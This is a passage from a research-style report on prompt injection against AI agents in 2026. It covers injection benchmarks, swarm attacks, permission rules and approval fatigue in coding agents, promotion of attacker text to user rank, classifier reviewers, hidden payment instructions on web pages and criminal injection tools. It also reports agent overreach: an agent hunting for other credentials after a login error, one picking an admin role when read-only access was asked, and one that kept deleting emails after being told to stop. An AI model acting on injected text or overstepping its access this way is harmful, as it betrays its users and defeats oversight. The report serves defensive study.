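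OpenAI's main claim was that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of its new model, failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection. This ratio does not show how many attacks still work, since a fall from 60% to 10% and a fall from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold. The attacks on Maria's assistant are also indirect, not direct. However, OpenAI may define direct injection differently from this report, since its sample attacks include fraudulent payment instructions and the theft of login credentials, which are typical of indirect injection.

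A different test showed hardly any change. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes results on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which extends the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan and its partners selected because the attacks worked on several models. The figures below show the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

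| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was thus about as easy to attack here as its predecessor, despite the sixfold improvement on OpenAI's own test. Both results can be correct, because a model can become very good at resisting the attacks it was trained on and still be vulnerable to a different set.

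Anthropic published these comparisons with its competitors' models, but the conditions did not obviously favour Claude. It tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. The more serious limitation is that participants wrote the attacks in early 2026, before Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 came out, and nobody adapted them to those models. Anthropic's previous system cards had also reported on a live competition against the new model, but the one for Opus 5 was not ready when its card appeared.

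Even 2.0% could matter when an attacker has many targets. A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate held outside the laboratory, an attacker who emailed 10,000 assistants once each would succeed about 20 times. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.5 that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. Real attackers might succeed less often because they know less about their target, or more often because they can write new attacks.

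OpenAI's statement of December 2025 is compatible with the progress since, because attack success rates can fall a long way without reaching zero or staying low. Google took the same view in April 2026, describing injection as a problem that a company cannot solve once and then stop working on.

It is hard to tell which developer has made the most progress, because they disclose different things. Anthropic reports attempts and scenarios, with and without safeguards, but many of its tests are private, and it replaces them when its models do too well. OpenAI emphasised an improvement over its previous model. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, provides the coding and screen-control results for Claude, and Reflection also had Gray Swan use it on Beam. But *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that Shade trained against Claude models, so its success rates on other companies' models are not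 directly comparable.

### Gemini 4 against a swarm of attackers

Google researchers produced the clearest evidence that a strong score on collected attacks can be misleading. Fewer than 1% of the attacks from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested whether a stronger attacker would succeed more often (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*).

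Their attacker consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams that each start with a different strategy. The agents test and revise injections in a loop like the one Nasr and colleagues used. They can look at the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another on a shared board. Each agent has 20 attempts, so the target faces at most 320 in each scenario.

Unusually, the attacker's goal in the 100 scenarios is harmless. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the injected text tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. A model might refuse to send out passwords because it recognises theft, even if it cannot tell whose instruction it is following. Harmless goals remove that clue and make the test stricter than most, since a model that recorded the blood pressure might still have refused to steal anything.

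The strongest attacker used Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers turned off the defences outside the target models. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

| Target | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
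| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models that score well on general tests of ability. Their results suggest that developers have to train models specifically to resist injection, because general ability does not guarantee resistance. Argon resisted far more often than any other target, which shows that such training can work, although attacks still succeeded against it in a third of the scenarios.

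These results also don't level off as Opus 4.5's did. Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts. If each attempt had a constant chance of success, it would have resisted in about 74% after 320, but it resisted in only 66%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives 10%, which matches the measured figure. With only 100 scenarios, the difference for Argon may be partly luck, but nothing suggests that the attackers were running out of breakable scenarios. Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, the swarm learns from its failures, so its attempts can improve over time.

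The results depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios over 150 attempts when the attacker was any of three older Gemini models, so a test using only one of them would have given it a perfect score. As an attacker, Argon was better than those models at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary part of the user's task, and its agents focused on promising ideas sooner. It did better still when it could learn from one scenario to the next. When it began with no recorded strategies but could save each one that worked, the share of scenarios Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted fell from 35% to 5%.

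The same advance that makes a model more resistant also makes it a better attacker. This helps developers first, because they can use the model to attack itself before release. Later, criminals may have a comparable model while many companies are still running agents from the year before.

The experiment does not show how often Google's products would fail. In a smaller test, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with its outside defences switched on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios with malicious goals, a weaker attacker and 25 attempts. They succeeded in six. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that training the model should be only one of several layers of defence.

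### More attacks, worse training

*PIPETTE*, the November 2026 study that Zorz reported on, found a case in which training a model on more attacks did not help more than training it on fewer.

He, Wang and colleagues used two published methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to train models that write injections. They ran each on the same 560 tasks, collected every injection that worked, and trained agents on the two collections. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

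The researchers then tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks using three kinds of attack that were not in the training, and reported the highest of the three success rates. That rate was 47.5% after reinforcement learning on the larger collection and 27.5% after the same training on the smaller one.

They attribute this to PISmith finding the same trick repeatedly. An attacker model that is rewarded for every success tends to repeat whatever works first, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both methods also reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so a model can earn that reward by rephrasing the same trick or adding irrelevant sentences. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick, but not necessarily others.

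The evidence for the main finding is weak. The researchers compared the two collections in four settings, using two small models and two training methods, and the larger collection gave worse results in three. In one of those three, the rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 successes out of 40 tasks. In the other two, the differences were only one and two tasks, and in the fourth setting the larger collection did better by one task. The two collections were also produced by different methods, so they differed in more than size. The study therefore does not show that adding duplicates to a good collection makes an agent less safe.

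Other results support the explanation better. The researchers used a language model to describe the strategy behind each successful text, reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well that set accounted for attacks it did not contain. As RL-Hammer's collection for Qwen3-4B grew, the score levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score also stopped improving early. The researchers then built their own attacker, which earns an extra reward for a successful text to the extent that known strategies fail to explain it. This attacker's score reached about 0.6.

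This attacker produced the largest collection, 8,299 texts, and the agents trained on it were the most resistant in all four settings. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour. A large collection is evidently not the problem if its texts are varied.

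However, training Llama-3.1-8B to copy examples from the earlier collections reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 40% to about 16%.

To avoid this, the researchers also changed how the agent learns. A single reward for a whole task does not show which step went wrong, so they compared how likely the agent was to produce each token when told to ignore the injected text and when told to obey it. Training then raised the probability of tokens that were more likely in the first case and lowered the probability of those that were more likely in the second. With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before any training.

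The complete system also resisted adaptive attacks. The success rate of the stronger of two attack searches fell from 92.5% to 10.0% of tasks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B. But both searches used a model with only four billion parameters to write the attacks, and a more capable attacker might succeed more often. Gemini 4 Argon also had a perfect score until it faced an attacker as capable as itself.

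## 2026: the permissions and approvals around coding agents

A coding agent usually has more authority than Maria's mail assistant. It runs commands on a programmer's own computer, where a single command can delete a folder or upload it. It also constantly reads strangers' text, because most projects contain code and documentation that other people wrote. Training does not stop every attack, and the harness largely determines how much harm a deceived agent can do.

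### How the harness decides what may run

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox limits what commands can do. By default they cannot reach the network, and on the user's computer they can usually touch only the current project. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user, for example before it runs a command outside the sandbox.

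Frequent questions slow the work down, so Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let users save allow rules. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, describe the resulting logic with sets. Let *S* be the set of actions that the sandbox permits, and let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the sets that the saved rules cover. The actions that run without asking are then

*A* = *S* ∪ *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …

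where ∪ means "combined with". The harness asks the user about any action outside *A*. If the user saves a rule covering a further set *R*, then *A* grows to *A* ∪ *R* and stays that size until somebody deletes the rule. OpenAI also lets users write rules that forbid commands, which this formula leaves out.

The harness checks only whether an action is in *A*, regardless of the agent's reason for it. It therefore asks the user to approve a harmless action outside *A* but runs a harmful one inside *A* without asking. This is a strength in that hostile text cannot make the harness run an action that no rule covers, but the text can influence which rules the agent asks the user to add.

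Suppose Daniel, a programmer at Maria's company, downloads a public project and asks his agent to run its tests. The tests need a data file from a website. The sandbox blocks the network, so the agent asks to fetch the file with curl, a standard command for transferring data. Daniel can approve this one command, or he can choose not to be asked again about any command that begins with "curl". The broader choice covers much more than data files:

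| Later action | Runs if Daniel approved the command once | Runs if he saved the "curl" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch another data file from the same site | Asks first | Yes |
| Download a program from an unknown site | Asks first | Yes |
| Upload a private file to a stranger's server | Asks first | Yes |
| Delete a folder outside the project | Asks first | Asks first |

Curl can send data as well as fetch it, and the rule checks only how the command begins. The sandbox had removed one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out, and the rule restored it. The rule may still apply weeks later, when Daniel has forgotten it.

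A rule that allows an interpreter, the software that runs programs in a language such as Python, is broader still, because a Python program can do almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June. It adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules that allow nearly as much.

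### When a project's contents shape the request

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controlled only a project's contents could get a coding agent to ask for an overly broad permission rule. The user made an ordinary request, such as to run the project. If the user then approved the rule, the agent would gain new standing permissions, the most lasting of the three kinds of privilege escalation.

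The researchers tested Codex CLI with two OpenAI models and Claude Code with two Anthropic models. Each of the four set-ups faced 25 cases, in which the attacker's goal was to read private files, send data out, delete files, download something or change a configuration. An automated attacker watched the product being tested work on the project's contents, then revised them.

With the tailored projects, the agent asked for a rule broad enough to serve the attacker's goal in 58 of the 100 cases. It never did so in unmodified projects. A blunt injected instruction to request the rule worked in 32 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for a suitable rule in 18 of its 25 cases with each method, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in nine cases with the tailored projects and one with the blunt instruction.

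The researchers then assumed that the user had approved all 58 requests, and the agent reached the harmful goal without another prompt in 47 cases (81%). No real users took part, so the study did not measure how often people would approve. If users had approved half of the requests at random, the attacker would have succeeded in about 24 of the original 100 cases.

The saved rule also mattered less than the 81% suggests. The harmful action matched the rule in 33 of the 47 successes. In the other 14, the agent reached the goal by other means it was already allowed to use. All three successes against Claude Sonnet 5 happened this way. The 58% is also a rate per case, measured after an attacker who could practise had searched for an attack that worked, so most hostile projects written without that practice would probably succeed less often.

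Still, the result shows a weakness in the approval prompt. Daniel sees a plausible reason for one download and a convenient option to stop further questions. If he chooses that option, the resulting rule will also apply to later tasks. Yang and colleagues found that the breadth of the suggested rule could depend on incidental details, such as how the agent wrote its command, so users may be wrong to assume that the harness has suggested the narrowest workable rule.

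### Text that gains rank

A harness can also give a stranger's words more authority by promoting them to a higher rank, without changing any permissions. He et al. tested this in August 2026.

This can happen during ordinary work. An agent often delegates part of a job to a subagent, a separate run of a model with a fresh context. The harness gives the subagent its task as a user message, even if the main agent copied that task from a stranger's file. Similarly, when an agent sets itself a long-running goal or schedules a task, the harness may save the text and later feed it back as if the user had just typed it.

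In one of the researchers' tests, GPT-5.5 in Codex read an instruction in a project file to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. It recognised the danger and refused, but when the same request reached a subagent as a user message, the subagent started the server.

He and colleagues repeated the experiment on six coding harnesses with 13 harmful goals, including stealing passwords, deleting a database and installing a remote back door. They left the malicious code readable so that no agent would fail just because the code was disguised. They allowed up to ten attempts per goal. The table compares promotion with the best of three older methods that left the text at the rank of tool output. The agents could act without any permission review.

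| Harness and model | Goals reached as tool output | Goals reached as a user message | Attempts that succeeded after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
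| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

In three of these harnesses, a second model can review the agent's actions. The older methods reached no goals with this review on, but promotion again reached all 13 goals on all three. In one case Codex's reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk, then approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The reviewer had inferred this from a message that the main agent wrote.

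*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) examined how common such routes are. The paper used an AI-assisted tool to trace where 12 harnesses get the text they put into a model's context. The tool verified 282 sources, including memory files, settings, add-on descriptions and folder names. Of these, 183 (65%) entered with the rank of a system instruction and only 30 with the rank of tool output.

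Codex and Claude Code treat a project's file of standing instructions as a user message, while Cline and OpenCode treat it as a system instruction, which has a higher rank. Li and colleagues found 1,761 candidate routes by which text could move from one source to another with a higher rank, a longer life or a wider reach. With GPT-5.5 running the agents, a test instruction had its intended effect on 58% of those routes. This doesn't mean that 58% of attacks would succeed, because the figure counts only which routes worked.

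### Why better training does not fix a false label

Training a model to rank instructions, as in Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy, does not help when the harness ranks an instruction wrongly. If the harness presents an attacker's text as the user's, the training helps the attacker, because it makes the model follow its user more reliably.

More training could teach the model to refuse some actions whoever requests them. Such refusals helped in another of He and colleagues' tests, where they planted harmful instructions in a subagent's system prompt. When the prompt described the harm openly, the attack achieved none of its 13 goals on Claude Code, with or without automatic review. But it achieved all of them when the harmful code was in a separate file. Programmers also have good reasons to delete databases, start servers and upload files, so a model that always refused these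 actions would be a poor assistant.

Bhattarai and Vu identify the underlying difficulty, which is that text alone cannot show whether someone has authorised an action, because that depends on the setting in which the agent runs. The words "Delete the test database" are the same whether they come from Daniel or a stranger. The harness has a record of where the words came from when it first reads the file, but loses it when it copies them into a new message. A repair would keep that record attached, as CaMeL does with its labels, and show it to both the subagent and the reviewer.

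This makes delegation harder, because a subagent that treats everything from a file as data cannot carry out the legitimate setup steps in a project's documentation unless the user confirms them. As a more modest first step, Li and colleagues propose that each vendor publish a "context manifest" listing what its harness loads and at what rank. A manifest would let a company see which files need protecting, though it would not stop an attack. Released versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline now mitigate the problems the researchers reported.

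### The case for asking a person

Yang and colleagues' experiment left out the person reading the approval prompt, who may have information that no software has. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent found several jobs on a shared system, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user could have said at once whether the job was theirs, through a channel that a stranger could not write to.

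Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found some support for asking users to approve each action. The study gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

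The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Yan's figures imply that people approving every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, which is far from reliable but much better than nothing. The prompts described consequences in ordinary language.

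A programmer sees many more than eighteen prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. The study notes that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

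### Approval fatigue

People who see many harmless permission prompts stop reading them closely, an effect known as approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore be a poor measure of how much they trust the agent.

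Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an artificial environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

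These results probably understate how well people perform at work. The testers were not protecting their own files, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was about to make automatic review the default. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have favored the classifier. But the testers' incentives don't easily explain the fall during a session, since those incentives were the same at the beginning and the end.

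Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are presumably safe and a careful reader would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, which is more telling because it suggests that people still consider what the agent should do, even if they no longer read each command.

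*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be monitoring the direction of the work instead of checking each command. That works for mistakes they can reverse, but interrupting the agent cannot bring back a file it has already sent out.

### Classifiers in place of prompts

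Claude Code addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing the project need no review. For most other actions, a fast check looks for any sign of danger, and a slower check reasons about the actions it flags. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and later versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan.

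Anthropic's developers removed tool outputs and the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input, leaving the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Text on a hostile web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and a deceived agent's explanations cannot influence it. If the agent tries to send passwords to an outside server, the classifier can detect that the user never asked for this without having the page that prompted it.

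The two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Usually the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 17% is about nine misses in a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different.

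The classifier is a clear improvement for a programmer who had switched off all permission prompts. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In a test by Trajectory Labs that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% without it. But only 0.09% had succeeded against the Claude models even with permission checks bypassed, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much Claude Code's classifier contributed. The attackers had also tuned their texts to an older Claude model, not to either company's reviewer.

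The results from He and colleagues show a weakness in the classifier's design. The classifier's input excludes tool output because strangers can write it, and includes user messages because only the user should be able to write them. Promoted text arrives as a user message. Anthropic anticipated this and has the classifier check a task before the main agent hands it to a subagent, while the task is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. Even so, promotion succeeded in 37.1% of attempts against Claude Code with automatic review on.

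Codex's reviewer is a separate agent that can read files before deciding. This helped it notice some of the code that He and colleagues had hidden in a separate file, but it also exposes the reviewer to more text that an attacker might have influenced. OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent is trained to finish the task and may treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, and it cannot widen the sandbox itself.

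### Giving the agent less to misuse

If an agent has no means of performing an action, approval by a tired person or a mistaken classifier can't make it happen. These limits apply however the model interprets its input, but they all make the agent less convenient to use.

A sandbox is the most general limit on what a coding agent can do. Anthropic calls it safe but demanding to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation. Users who find this tedious may turn the sandbox off or approve actions that break the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which "always allow" reduces fatigue by quietly widening what the user trusts, and automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if somebody has set the sandbox up correctly.

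Network limits block data theft more precisely. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company's own agents may contact expected addresses, cannot contact certain others and need approval for unfamiliar ones. Such a policy would stop the third action in Daniel's table, even with the curl rule in place, if it applies independently of saved rules. It would not stop an agent from deleting files or a permitted service from forwarding data elsewhere, as in EchoLeak.

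Daniel could also narrow the rule to allow downloads from one site instead of every command beginning with "curl", but the agent would then have to ask again for the next site. He could also let the rule expire. Codex and Copilot CLI, a coding agent from GitHub, both let users approve either one action or similar actions for a session or longer. Expiry protects later projects but may not help in the current one, since in Yang and colleagues' experiment the harmful action came directly after the user approved the rule. They point to a stricter design, CapScope, which sets an upper limit on the agent's authority before the agent reads any untrusted text.

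*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system that ties each permission to a particular piece of data and the person or company that may receive it. For example, GAAP asks the user whether an airline may have their passport number, stores the answer, and tracks the data through later tasks. One answer can therefore cover many tool calls without permitting any other recipient. In tests, GAAP blocked every disclosure attack and lowered task completion by at most 10%. It was designed for personal assistants like Maria's, whose tools have clearly described inputs. Data is much harder to track in a coding agent, because the agent writes its own commands as it works.

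The agent's credentials also limit what an injection can do. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster. Agents that lack access to something may also look for another way in. One met a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other tokens. If Daniel applies least privilege to the task, by giving the agent a separate credential that can only read the one repository it needs and keeping his own out of its reach, an attacker gains little from a successful injection.

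Someone still has to create and revoke these credentials and predict what each task will need. Stanley and colleagues describe MiniScope, a tool that calculates the smallest set of account permissions a task needs and asks the user to approve it. Leaving the choice to the agent is risky. When an Anthropic staff member asked for read-only access to billing, Claude picked a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it.

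These limits fail if the agent can edit them. Claude Code therefore ignores a project's own settings file if the file would switch on auto mode or bypass permissions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and auto mode blocks changes to the agent's permission settings. Instruction files are harder to protect. Of the 282 sources that Li and colleagues verified, 181 belonged to the project, where agents normally need to write. Locking them would prevent hostile text from being saved there, but Daniel would have to update the project's instructions himself.

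### Saving the questions for what matters

With these limits in place, the harness could require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or publishing code. Fewer approval prompts should reduce fatigue, but each prompt also has to describe the action accurately.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests confirmation prompts tied to an action's actual effects. With simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with an average of only 0.75 prompts each. But an attacker who made the agent ask repeatedly got approval 45% to 60% of the time when the number of requests was limited, and every time when it was not. The simulation assumed that approvers tend to tire, so the exact rates are unlikely to carry over to people. The results suggest that after several refusals a harness should stop the agent instead of asking again.

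Irreversible actions are not always easy to recognise, either. For example, a file that is routinely sent to colleagues may be leaked if it is sent to a public site. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether a code upload is going to a public or private destination before deciding whether to approve it. Anthropic has also set categories of action, including data theft, that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants such an action must run it personally or leave auto mode.

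### Models as insider risks

On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should apply this caution to every advanced model they use. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) compares a model to a powerful employee. Companies limit these employees' access and log their actions, even when they trust them, because anyone can make a mistake or be compromised. An agent hijacked by prompt injection closely resembles a compromised employee because it has legitimate access but follows an attacker's instructions.

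Nadella's main practical point is that the controls must sit outside the model. He accepts that models can test and check one another, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque system monitoring another. Such monitoring can fail, as when Codex's reviewer approved an action it had rated as high risk. Anthropic's experiment suggests that relying on tired people instead would be worse. The two findings are compatible if fixed limits apply first and the classifier judges only the actions they allow.

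In *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Constantin (2026) reports that Nadella's seven rules include a way to stop a model in an emergency. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Her instructions were just more text in the agent's context, so an emergency brake also has to work from outside the agent.

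The comparison with employees is weakest on identity. Each employee has their own account, so the company can tell who did what, but Daniel's agent usually works through his account. If the agent publishes private code, the action will be logged under Daniel's name. Giving the agent its own account would make the record accurate and let the company cut off the agent without locking Daniel out, but the company would then have another set of permissions to keep narrow.

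## 2026: attacks by criminals and the official response

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, and even EchoLeak has no known victims. The evidence that prompt injection has harmed anyone varies greatly in strength, and news reports often treat weak and strong evidence alike. A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack can work. Hostile text on a public web page shows that somebody has tried the idea, though an agent may never have read it. In an attempted attack, somebody tries to profit or do damage through agents in real use, whether or not any agent obeys. A confirmed loss requires a victim and some evidence that injection caused the loss.

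### Hostile text on public web pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of a public web archive from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injected texts on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Data from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

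Most of these texts came from the sites' own operators, and only 1.4% from comments and other contributions by visitors. The researchers sorted them by purpose, giving some texts more than one:

| Purpose | Texts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system reading the page | 8,894 | A request to output random numbers |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | A ban on using the page for training |
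| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | A request to include a particular word in the reply |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | A request to do something unrelated |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | A request for a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | A request for confidential instructions or secrets |

Another 157 texts, counted under disruption, contained destructive commands, such as commands to delete files or databases. Much of the rest reflects a conflict between website owners and the companies that collect their pages.

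In 5,200 trials, the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing such texts, and few obeyed. Smaller models that received the page as plain text obeyed most often, at a rate of 8%. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. About half the texts were also in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. An agent reads these headers only if its harness includes them in the context.

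Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning the same archive with a phrase search, a language model and human reviewers. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and a few attempts at theft or destruction that looked like experiments by individual site owners. Texts in the malicious category increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers and reported no victims.

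Both scans are better at finding crude injections than skilled ones. The EchoLeak email never mentioned AI and read like ordinary office mail, so a search for typical phrases would probably have missed it. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, which is how an attacker would reach Maria.

### Sites that try to make agents pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 6 July that the security company Zscaler had found pages with a clearer criminal purpose. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library and appeared prominently in search results for that library. It used text positioned off the visible page to tell agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and to explain how to pay by card or send a small amount of cryptocurrency. The same claim appeared in the page's metadata, which some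 agents may trust more than ordinary text. The site also asked human visitors to pay.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a test of 26 models in an agent that could browse and make payments. Four paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. The agent had no spending limit and used no real money. In a separate test, Zscaler used a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake site as genuine under some conditions, but none did when the real site was available for comparison.

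Somebody built these sites to collect money, so they are attempted attacks, but there is no evidence that an agent outside the laboratory paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* notes that none matched the small sum requested. Zscaler suggests the payments may have come from earlier scams.

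Even so, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". The OECD's incident monitor labels that summary as AI-generated. The mistake may come partly from Zscaler's description of the sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". Anyone who counts incidents from such databases should therefore check the original report.

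### Tools for sale and a rising count

In August 2026, news articles reported that criminals were adopting prompt injection. One of them, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), relied on *Notes from Underground*, which the security company Proofpoint had published in July. *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

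The calendar tool relies on the same automatic calendar entries as the Gemini attack by Nassi and colleagues. One sample PDF looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement. It contained no harmful code, only a sentence addressed to an agent, so it is unsurprising that none of the antivirus products on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged it. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would read the sentence where the tool had put it.

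Proofpoint's evidence shows that criminals expect to find buyers, but it doesn't show how many people subscribed or whether any agent followed the injected instructions. The company had seen little use of the technique and suggested that criminals have little reason to switch to it while tricking people still works well. The prices make this plausible, because at $3 per payment an attacker would need 50 successful payments a month to cover a $150 subscription, although a single stolen password could be worth much more.

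Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) counts detections by the company's own products. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything observed, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Agents' prompts often contain whole web pages and documents, so the company considers the rise consistent with more indirect injection.

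The fivefold rise in detections in long prompts could also have come from wider use of agents, which increases the share of prompts that are long and therefore the number of false alarms in them. A detection shows only that software flagged a text, not that a criminal wrote it or that an agent would have obeyed it. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) repeats the fivefold figure without mentioning that it covers only long prompts.

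Microsoft found better evidence of deliberate use. According to Check Point Research, it discovered 50 cases in which 31 companies had put hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. When a user clicked one, the instructions told the assistant to save a note in its memory that the company was a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses seeking better recommendations. The attack needed a click, but it used the kind of lasting memory entry that Rehberger had demonstrated in 2024.

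### Confirmed losses

A theft in May 2026 provides the clearest case of money lost through injected text. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, had automatically created a wallet for the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr's own bot, Bankrbot, carried out commands that it found in public posts. Press accounts give the following sequence:

1. The attacker gave the wallet a non-fungible token, a unique digital item, which unlocked its tools for transferring money.
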